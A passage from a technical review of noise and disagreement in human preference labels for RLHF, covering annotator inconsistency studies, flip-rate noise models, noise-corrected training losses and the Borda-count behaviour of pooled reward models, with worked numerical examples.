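In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that many labels record no preference at all. They searched two existing datasets for people who had scored two nearly identical items. In PRISM, people rated AI answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

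A person's ratings can drift without changing which answers they prefer. Someone who scores two answers 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the first.

The PRISM figure has a more basic problem, because the search matched prompts but not answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the person scored two different answers, so different scores don't necessarily contradict each other. An appendix also counts 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent, and the paper doesn't explain why the main analysis has only 683.

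Requiring the same model as well leaves 44 exact repeats, which Ghafouri and colleagues sorted by hand.

| Category | Cases | What they take it to mean | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The person has no preference and answers because the task demands it | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
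| Measurement artefact | 4 | The person misread the answer or the task | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | 1 | The person has a real view that has not settled | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The term "non-attitude" comes from Philip Converse's 1964 research on public opinion, which found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related.

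The table's 44 cases were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the proportions describe contradictions, not labels in general. The paper gives no rate of inconsistency for exact repeats. The sorting also depends heavily on the content of the exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They offer this pattern as support for their categories, but their way of sorting nearly guarantees it. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference could produce the same scores.

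The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs to be equivalent in meaning. In the other four, they judged one request more harmful, for example because it sought pupils' personal details as well as their grades. These four pairs supply 392 of the observations, and a careful person should score the two prompts in each pair differently. By the paper's own classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations come from people who rated the worse request more than 15 points higher. The 281 observations on equivalent pairs give a fairer measure of inconsistency. Of these, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

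Inconsistency also varied between the equivalent pairs. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% did, but the average scores were almost equal (48 and 49) because the upward and downward shifts cancelled out. For two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and the averages differed by 15 points. Averaging over more people would remove the inconsistency for the app questions but not for the reactor requests. The reactor gap may not be a mistake, since a reader could reasonably rate ignoring alarms differently from suppressing an automatic shutdown.

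Ghafouri and colleagues argue that less consistent annotators also lean in one direction. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator, and the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. The ratio compares the spread of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread across random sets of that person's scores, and doesn't use repeated ratings of the same item. Someone who rates mild privacy requests lower than serious ones therefore gets a higher ratio than someone who rates them all at 90. The 13-point difference may only mean that people who judge case by case are more lenient.

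Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing annotators with high ratios changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation with five annotators per prompt, in which 17 verdicts changed when only low-ratio annotators voted and 11 changed when only high-ratio annotators did, but it doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%. They also don't compare this with removing half the annotators at random, which would change some verdicts too where opinion is closely divided. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

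Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who passed attention checks and did well on clear cases, and they vary with wording and content. They add that demographic, political and psychological traits predict almost none of the variation in the ratio, and that the annotators do not divide into a good group and a bad one. The three equivalent pairs are better evidence against inattention. Largely the same people rated all three, so careless scoring should have affected the Goldman Sachs questions too. The 5% rate there suggests that carelessness explains only a small part of the 22% and 24% on the other two pairs. The argument against inattention is less convincing for the 25 non-attitudes, because a greeting is where a bored annotator would stop reading.

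### People who disagree with each other

Recent agreement rates for experts are close to the 73% among InstructGPT's labelers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 on law and 0.35 on the arts. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, only 56% of the time. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), agreement fell from 94% on ordinary prompts to 40% on prompts personalised for a particular user, though the sample was very small.

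Mistakes and different preferences can produce the same agreement rate, so none of these rates shows that people want different things. By the formula above, two people with identical preferences and a flip rate of 16% would agree 73% of the time. So would two people who never make a mistake but have opposite preferences on 27% of pairs.

Separating these explanations requires measuring both kinds of agreement on the same task. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, raters agreed with their own earlier comparisons (0.51) much more than with one another's (0.24). If independent mistakes were the only cause of disagreement, the two numbers would be about equal, because raters with the same preferences would agree with each other as often as with themselves. Although some raters may have remembered their earlier answers, which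 would exaggerate the gap, its size suggests that raters also had different standards.

The cause of disagreement also determines how accurate a reward model can be. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71% agreement as a practical ceiling on accuracy. That is correct if experts all agree on some pairs and are equally likely to choose either option on the rest. But if each expert departs from the majority view equally often on every pair, a model that always picked the majority view would match 83% of the labels. Three labels per pair can't distinguish these cases, because in both of them all three experts would agree on about 57% of pairs, close to the observed 58%.

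In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of disagreement in the answers themselves. The paper first appeared in October 2024 and concerns the models of that time. It uses two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. After setting aside cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent, they found that annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these pairs and developed ten categories of cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

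| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

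Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the pairs and had no repeat labels to show whether each person would choose the same way again. When two responses differ in length, annotators may disagree because they have firm and opposite tastes, or because the difference makes the choice so close that each of them wavers.

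They also trained reward models on these labels and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores, gave an average reward gap of 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed and 1.34 on pairs where they strongly preferred opposite answers. Bradley-Terry models also gave large reward gaps on divided pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of only the majority's. A gap near zero would have fitted an even split, so the models had apparently not learned which pairs would divide people. Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, an idea close to the Gaussian reward model.

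The choice of annotators may matter too. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts compared every pair of answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts' labels differed half the time, counting a tie as a separate label. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups named opposite winners 9% of the time. Chance could produce this rate even if experts and crowdworkers had the same tastes. If all four people came from one population in which each person picks the more popular answer 82% of the time, both members of a group would sometimes pick the less popular one, and the groups would name opposite winners on about 9% of such pairs. Using one group's labels instead of the other's changed each AI model's win rate by about 2 percentage points and left the ranking of the six models unchanged.

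*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence of lasting differences between raters. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some of the disagreement came from differences in strictness, with average ratings up to 1.69 points apart on a five-point scale. Such differences in scale use are common. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator judging aesthetic quality gave extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%.

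Comparisons would remove a constant difference in strictness, but not the differences in clinical outlook that Jafari and colleagues found. In interviews, the psychiatrists described distinct outlooks that emphasised safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is. Each psychiatrist was applying a coherent standard, so averaging their scores would not correct a mistake.

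### Which errors average out

Random errors, such as momentary slips and wavering on close calls, cancel out over many labels of the same comparison. People with no preference also do little harm if they choose at random, because with enough labels the estimated reward gap correctly approaches zero. But if they fall back on a habit, such as always choosing the longer response, their labels look consistent and the reward model learns the habit.

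Wording and instructions affect labels systematically. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators considered the two versions equivalent. If a question's wording pushes everyone the same way, collecting more labels with that wording makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. Researchers have to vary the wording to detect the bias.

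Vague criteria cause a different systematic error, which asking the same person again can't detect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were and gave stable answers when they later saw the same pair in reverse order. But they agreed with one another much more about similarity of form (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) than about similarity of meaning (0.33). Similarly, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will label consistently but still disagree with a colleague who takes it to mean "supportive".

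Differences in taste can look like random error. If 70% of people prefer A and each label comes from a randomly chosen person, the labels favour A 70% of the time, just as they would if everyone preferred A but gave the wrong label 30% of the time. More labels of this kind make the 70% estimate more precise but don't distinguish the two cases. The minority labels are mistakes only in the second case.

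Wu's training experiments show that the damage from wrong labels depends greatly on which labels are wrong. Reversing a random 10% of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of labels with the clearest preferences flipped 23% of the model's preferences, while reversing the 30% with the closest calls flipped 40%, nearly as many as reversing a random half of all labels (44%). A person would have to be biased to get every close call wrong. Someone who is merely uncertain gets at most half of them wrong, so ordinary wavering does less damage.

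The noise models that later methods rely on mostly assume random errors, and a dataset with one label per pair offers little way to check that assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add about 5% to the cost. Such repeats would measure slips and wavering, but detecting stable differences between people requires several annotators per item, which is still rare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one exception, the Community Alignment dataset, in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts.

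## What each noise assumption allows one to recover

When each pair has only one label, a researcher can't measure the noise and has to assume something about it. A stronger assumption lets the labels determine more about the reward but is more likely to be false. Under a very weak assumption, such as that a limited number of labels are wrong but could be any of them, the researcher may be unable to tell which of two outputs people prefer.

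### Logistic noise alone

The strongest assumption is that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, picking A over B with probability $p = \sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the reward gap, and that every label records the choice correctly. If the choice probabilities are known exactly, they determine the reward gap between any two outputs linked by a chain of comparisons.

This assumption is most fragile for wide gaps, because their estimated size depends on rare mistakes, so a few stray labels can distort it badly. If 2% of labels are misclicks, a true gap of 4.39, at which people pick the better output 98.8% of the time, is estimated as 3.42, and a true gap of 7 is estimated as 3.85. Even an infinite gap would be estimated as 3.89, because 2% of the labels would still favour the worse output.

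### Flips at one rate

A slightly weaker assumption allows for misclicks. A person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then something reverses the label with probability $e$, the flip rate, regardless of who the person is or what the outputs contain. A label favours A if the person chose A and no flip occurred, or if they chose B and a flip did occur. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

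$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random. A random answer matches the choice the person would otherwise have made half the time, so this is equivalent to flipping each label with probability $e = 0.05$.

Equal flips don't change which output wins. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right),$$

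so if $e$ is below one half, $q$ and $p$ lie on the same side of one half. Flips also pull every output's win total toward the average by the same factor. With unlimited labels and equally many comparisons of every pair, a model that ignores flips will therefore still rank all the outputs correctly.

However, a model that assumes no flips will estimate the gaps incorrectly. If $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.2, the observed share is 0.74, and the model will estimate a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Labels for this pair alone cannot show which gap is correct, no matter how many are collected.

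A chain of comparisons can provide evidence of flipped labels. Suppose that people choose A over B with probability 0.9 and B over C with probability 0.9, and that 20% of labels are flipped. The true reward gap between A and C is then 4.39, so people choose A over C 98.8% of the time, but flips reduce the observed share to about 79%. A model that assumes no flips would estimate this gap as 1.34. It would also estimate the gaps between A and B and between B and C as about 1.05 each, which add up to 2.09 instead of 1.34.

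The three shares even determine the flip rate. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the amounts by which the shares for A over B, B over C and A over C exceed one half. If the gaps have to add up once the flips are removed, then

$$e = \frac12 - \sqrt{\frac{abc}{a+b-c}}.$$

In the example, $a$ and $b$ are 0.24 and $c$ is 0.293, which gives $e = 0.2$. With 100 answers for each pair, the standard error of this estimate is about 5 percentage points. For the thirty answers about A, B and C from the start of this problem, the formula has a negative number under the square root. The majorities in those answers formed a cycle, which equal flips can't create because they never change a winner.

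This method works only if the noise is logistic. Suppose there are no flips, but people's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which makes mistakes on wide gaps more common than logistic noise does. If A beats B and B beats C, each 74% of the time, then A beats C 84% of the time, and the formula gives a flip rate of 12% when the true rate is zero. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, A beats C 90% of the time and the formula gives a flip rate of −4%. A researcher can tell from the negative rate that the noise model is wrong, but could easily accept the 12% as correct.

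### A loss that corrects for flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can use a training loss that removes its effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived such a loss for direct preference optimization in *Provably Robust DPO* and showed that it also applies to reward models.

Let $z$ be the model's reward gap in favour of the labelled winner. The ordinary loss for one label is $L(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, and reversing the label changes $z$ to $-z$. The goal is a new loss $\hat L$ whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. This gives one equation for each possible unflipped label:

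$$(1-e)\hat L(z) + e\hat L(-z) = L(z), \qquad (1-e)\hat L(-z) + e\hat L(z) = L(-z).$$

Multiplying the first by $1-e$ and the second by $e$, then subtracting, eliminates $\hat L(-z)$ and leaves

$$\hat L(z) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(z) - e\,L(-z)}{1-2e}.$$

Two other losses also use a known flip rate. The conservative loss, which some developers already used, replaces the corrected loss's minus sign with a plus sign and drops its denominator. The likelihood loss puts the flip formula inside the logarithm. The table gives the gap that each loss produces from unlimited labels when the observed share is 74%, the flip rate is 20% and the true gap is 2.20.

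| Loss | Formula for one label | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $L(z)$ | 1.05 |
| Conservative | $(1-e)L(z) + eL(-z)$ | 0.59 |
| Likelihood | $-\log[(1-e)\sigma(z) + e\sigma(-z)]$ | 2.20 |
| Corrected | $[(1-e)L(z) - eL(-z)]/(1-2e)$ | 2.20 |

The conservative loss moves the estimate further from the true reward because it adds flips to labels that already contain them. It may still help prevent a network from becoming overconfident.

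The likelihood loss gives the right gap, as the table shows, and limits the damage from any single wrong label. With a flip rate of 20%, one label can add at most $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, to the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased because its average differs from the ordinary loss on clean labels. The corrected loss is less stable. It simplifies to $L(z) - ez/(1-2e)$, which falls without limit as $z$ grows. If 9 out of 10 labels for a pair favour A and the flip rate is 20%, the corrected loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

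For a linear model, they prove that the estimation error is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of labels. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy therefore grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$. This is about 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at a flip rate of 40%. For neural networks their bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, so the guarantee is weaker for the models that developers actually use.

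To test the method, they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the true reward. They built 10,000 training comparisons, discarding close ones, and reversed a random 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, direct preference optimization earned an average reward of 0.88 with the ordinary loss, 0.83 with the conservative loss and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched the result with clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, the averages were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, respectively. The corrected loss did best in both experiments, while the conservative loss beat the ordinary loss only in the second.

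The researchers knew the flip rate in this test because they had flipped the labels themselves. For real data, they suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. Overestimating the rate causes a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. With an observed share of 74% and a true flip rate of 20%, the correct gap is 2.20. Assuming a rate of 10% gives 1.39, while assuming 25% gives 3.89.

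### Flips that depend on the annotator

Annotators differ in how careful they are, so each annotator $k$ might have their own flip rate $e_k$:

$$q_k = (1-2e_k)\,p + e_k.$$

If each pair has one right answer that every annotator is trying to give, three annotators are enough to reveal all three rates, without a reward model or a logistic curve. If annotators $i$ and $j$ make mistakes independently and agree on a share $t_{ij}$ of pairs, then

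$$2t_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j).$$

Three annotators give three such equations. If the first and second agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, their flip rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, assuming all three are right more often than not.

This calculation fails when annotators share mistakes. Suppose all three annotators are wrong 20% of the time, but the first two always make the same mistakes because they both favour longer answers, while the third's mistakes are independent of theirs. The first two agree with each other on every pair and with the third on 68% of pairs. The equations then give the first two a flip rate of zero and the third a flip rate of 32%. An annotator whose values differ from everyone else's will look unreliable for the same reason.

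Most datasets don't have enough overlap between annotators for this direct approach, so newer methods estimate the flip rates and the reward together. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, use an approach that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979 for estimating the reliability of individual raters. Let $p$ be the probability that the current reward gives to the labelled winner. The probability that annotator $k$'s label is correct is then

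$$w = \frac{(1-e_k)\,p}{(1-e_k)\,p + e_k\,(1-p)}.$$

The algorithm trains the reward with weight $w$ on each label and $1-w$ on its reverse, sets each annotator's flip rate to the average $1-w$ over their labels, and repeats. For an annotator with a flip rate of 20%, a label that is 90% likely under the current reward gets a $w$ of 0.97. A label that is 10% likely gets 0.31, so it counts as evidence for the opposite preference.

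Cao and colleagues prove that these updates find the true flip rates if the reward already gives the right choice probabilities and those probabilities aren't all one half. But a developer who had such a reward wouldn't need the method. If the initial reward undervalues concise answers, people who prefer them will appear to make more mistakes, their labels will count for less, and the next reward may undervalue concise answers even more. Cao and colleagues openly accept part of this consequence. They want a single collective preference, so they treat legitimate disagreement as equivalent to noise.

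Huang, Zong and colleagues also use the degree of consensus in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). Their method, reliability-guided preference optimization, estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the most likely true labels, and gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. They report better results than standard methods. This weighting is reasonable if disagreement comes from mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, a 60–40 split shows that the reward gap is small, and giving such pairs less weight discards some of that evidence.

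### Flips that depend on the content

Some comparisons are harder than others, and a tired annotator is more likely to misjudge two long technical answers than two short greetings. Let each comparison $x$ have its own flip rate:

$$q_x = (1-2e_x)\,p + e_x.$$

The majority label now identifies the preferred answer in a pair only if that pair's flip rate is below one half. Suppose that people who understood two medical answers would choose A 90% of the time, but a persuasive error in B flips 60% of the labels. A then gets only 42% of the labels, and collecting more labels makes the wrong result look more certain.

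Content-dependent flips can also produce a wrong ranking without reversing any compared pair. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, C beats B with probability 0.8, and nobody compares A with C. The true reward gaps over B are 2.20 for A and 1.39 for C, so A is the best answer. If flips affect 30% of the labels only when A is compared with B, A's observed share of wins falls to 66% and its apparent lead over B falls to 0.66. A and C both still beat B, but C now appears better than A.

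The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, and 30% of the labels for the shorter answer flip while none of the labels for the longer one do. The shorter answer's share falls to 42% and the longer answer wins, though only 18% of all labels have flipped. If 18% of labels had flipped at random, the shorter answer would still have won with 56%.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to learn which pairs are prone to flips. Their method, flipping-aware direct preference optimization (FA-DPO), uses the likelihood loss with a separate flip rate for each comparison:

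$$-\log\big[(1-e_x)\,p + e_x\,(1-p)\big], \qquad e_x = \sigma\big(\omega^\top h(x) + \omega_0\big).$$

Here $p$ is again the model's probability for the labelled winner. The list $h(x)$ describes the pair using its answers' lengths, how predictable their text is under the language model, and their estimated rewards. Training alternates between updating the flip model's weights $\omega$ and updating the language model.

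The effect is to change how strongly each label influences training. Compared with ordinary training, FA-DPO multiplies a label's influence by

$$\frac{(1-2e_x)\,p}{(1-2e_x)\,p + e_x}.$$

At a flip rate of 20%, this weight is 0.73 for a label to which the model assigns a probability of 90%, and 0.23 for one to which it assigns 10%. A label with an estimated flip rate of one half has no influence, and above one half the model learns the opposite of the label.

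Xu and colleagues prove that the method finds the same reward as training on clean labels if the flip model is correct, and that the flip model's weights converge quickly to the right values if the reward is correct. Neither result shows that training will correct both if both start out wrong. The labels alone can't rule out a completely reversed solution, because replacing every $p$ with $1-p$ and every $e_x$ with $1-e_x$ leaves the observed shares unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity for people who choose what they like less. The method avoids this only by starting from a language model that is already roughly right.

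The flip model also can't represent errors that favour one side. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose features that stay the same when the two answers are swapped, such as the average length and the absolute difference in length. A pair in which the longer answer is better can therefore get the same flip rate as a pair in which the shorter one is better, even though a habit of choosing longer answers would cause errors only in the second.

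In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues built a random flip model of the same logistic kind and reversed every label whose flip probability exceeded 80%. They adjusted this model to control the total number of reversed labels, then trained a small language model on two datasets. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI-generated labels, FA-DPO picked the preferred answer in 71% of test pairs when 40% of the training labels were reversed. The figure was 52% for ordinary direct preference optimization, 54% for the best competing method, and 48%, worse than guessing, for Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss.

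These results show that a model can learn and undo a regular pattern of errors. They are less informative about human mistakes because the error patterns came from the same family of formulas that FA-DPO fits. Xu and colleagues made the task harder, though, by giving the fitted flip model only the length features. FA-DPO's accuracy was 67% with 10% of labels reversed, slightly lower than with 40% reversed, perhaps because a rule that affects more labels is easier to learn.

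### Hidden differences between people

All the flip models assume that there is one underlying preference and that departures from it are errors, which is false if people want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Let $z$ now stand for the hidden context, such as who is judging, and let $u(A,z)$ be the value of output A in that context. If there are no ties, the share of labels that favour A over B is

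$$p(A,B) = P_z\big[u(A,z) > u(B,z)\big].$$

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled preference labels provably ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This is because the equation for the fitted scores makes each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If people compare every pair equally often, an output with more wins must therefore get a higher score.

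Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A > B > C, and the other 40% rank them B > C > A. Then A beats both B and C 60–40, and B beats C 100–0.

| Output | Average share of labels won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.31 |
| B | 70% | 0 |
| C | 20% | −1.55 |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. It predicts that 42% of people will choose A over B, but 60% do. If C, which nobody ranks first, were removed, A would get a higher score than B.

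Annotators can exploit this. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its labels on average and A would come first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that pooling labels gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The exact result requires that people compare every pair of outputs equally often and that the model can give each output any score. Real reward models meet neither condition, because a dataset may contain only two answers for each prompt and a network's score for one answer affects its scores for similar answers. The Borda count therefore only approximates what a real reward model learns, and changing which outputs people compare can change the model's ranking.

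The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would rather read something else. Suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. The average gain is 1.2 points per person, yet users will prefer the answer without the grant in 80% of the labeled comparisons.

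Pooled labels rank outputs by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, and if a mild technical condition holds. The grant example violates the same-distribution assumption because opinions vary much more about one answer than about the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking by average value in every case, even from unlimited comparisons.

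They propose a method that at least detects such variation. It estimates a distribution of values for each output, described for example by an average and a variance, much like the Gaussian reward model of Fang and colleagues. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In the fitted model, the text itself explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for both together. The method thus detected the mixture of criteria without any information about it. A low percentage doesn't show that people disagree, though, because hidden context also includes inconsistency in one person's judgments.

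The estimated range can be useful even when its cause is unclear. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of labels preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the low end of its estimated range reduced this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only from 68% to 66%.

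### A limited number of arbitrary corruptions

The weakest assumption is that at most a share $\delta$ of the labels is wrong, with no restriction on which ones or why. If up to this share of a pair's labels may be wrong, then the share $s$ that A would have received from clean labels satisfies

$$q - \delta \le s \le q + \delta.$$

Suppose that A wins 74 of 100 comparisons with B and that up to 10 labels may be corrupt. Without corruption, A's share of wins would lie between 64% and 84%, so under the Bradley-Terry model the estimated reward gap lies between 0.58 and 1.66, with A ahead throughout. More labels would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow this range, as long as the corrupt share could still be 10%.

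The limit often applies to the whole dataset rather than to each pair, so the corrupted labels may be concentrated where they do the most damage. In the thirty answers about A, B and C, the outputs won 11, 10 and 9 comparisons, so reversing one answer that preferred A to B would put B first. If a dataset has one label per pair and 10% of the labels may be wrong, no single label can be trusted without assumptions about how the reward varies between similar outputs.

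In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make such an assumption for scores given to single answers. Their method looks for scores that fit poorly with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning, and leaves a chosen share of the data out of training. In a small artificial example, leaving out 40% removed every wrong score. They prove an upper limit on the model's error, but only for the data the method keeps. The method is useful against isolated mistakes but gives less protection against a mistake that annotators repeat on every similar answer, because those scores fit well with one another.

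Choosing how much to discard is also difficult. Pan and colleagues used an automatic tool to look for suspicious labels in five datasets. It flagged from 1% of the labels in one dataset to 48% in SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments. The flagged SHP labels can't all be random flips, because with a flip rate of 48% no comment could have won more than 52% of its comparisons, however good it was. Close calls and unusual tastes probably account for many of the flagged labels, and discarding those would make people's preferences look more consistent than they are.

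### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how much random label flipping reward models can withstand. They flipped random labels in four public datasets and trained reward models from four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of labels had been flipped.

The detailed results are less reassuring. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so a model that keeps 90% of its best accuracy by falling from 70% to 63% has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

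The models' confidence fell too, with predicted probabilities moving toward one half as the flip rate rose. Accuracy fell less than confidence because it depends only on which response wins. At a flip rate of 30%, the flip formula turns a 90% preference into a 66% one, so the same response wins but the gap is much smaller. Smaller gaps matter when developers train a language model on the reward. Adjusting the penalty for drifting can't fully compensate, because flips shrink wide gaps proportionally more than narrow ones.

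In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests with labels that also record the strength of a preference, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Their model learns thresholds that divide the reward gap into seven ranges, one for each label. They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the training labels in two ways and measured accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

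| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, one-step shift | RewardBench, random label | RM-Bench, one-step shift | RM-Bench, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

The experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues shows that their model tolerates imprecise reports of preference strength when most winners stay the same. Each one-step shift went up or down with equal probability, so it didn't push the labels in any one direction, although the paper calls the shift systematic and concludes that the model's thresholds absorb systematic bias. A one-step shift also can't reverse a preference, because a slight preference for A becomes either a tie or a stronger preference for A.

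They also conclude that replacing 25% of labels at random does no harm, which holds on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by 4 percentage points. That fall may be due to chance, since shifting 75% of the labels gave a result 4 points lower than shifting all of them. Also, only three of the seven possible labels favour the other output, so replacing half of the labels at random reverses about 21% of the preferences.

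Random flips are a poor substitute for systematic error because they don't depend on the content of the answers. A model is trained on many similar pairs, and the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones on every kind of pair. If annotators consistently choose confident answers over accurate ones, the wrong labels may be in the majority wherever confidence and accuracy conflict, and the model will learn to reward confidence.

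Reversing labels according to content may reduce accuracy much more than reversing them at random. When Xu and colleagues' flip model reversed 30% of UltraFeedback's labels according to content, the accuracy of ordinary direct preference optimization fell from 68% to 55%. Shen and colleagues' reward models kept at least 93% of their accuracy on the same dataset after 30% of the labels had been reversed at random. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

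Flipping experiments also can't measure errors already in the data. Shen and colleagues tested their models partly on held-out labels from the same datasets and treated these as correct. If the original annotators habitually preferred longer answers, a reward model that learned this habit would score higher on those labels.

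## Testing whether any reward fits the labels

Most of the noise models above assume that people's choices come from a reward. The labels may support this assumption if the reward only has to rank outputs as the majority does, but not if it has to predict how often people choose each output, which is a much stronger requirement.

### When a reward can rank the majorities

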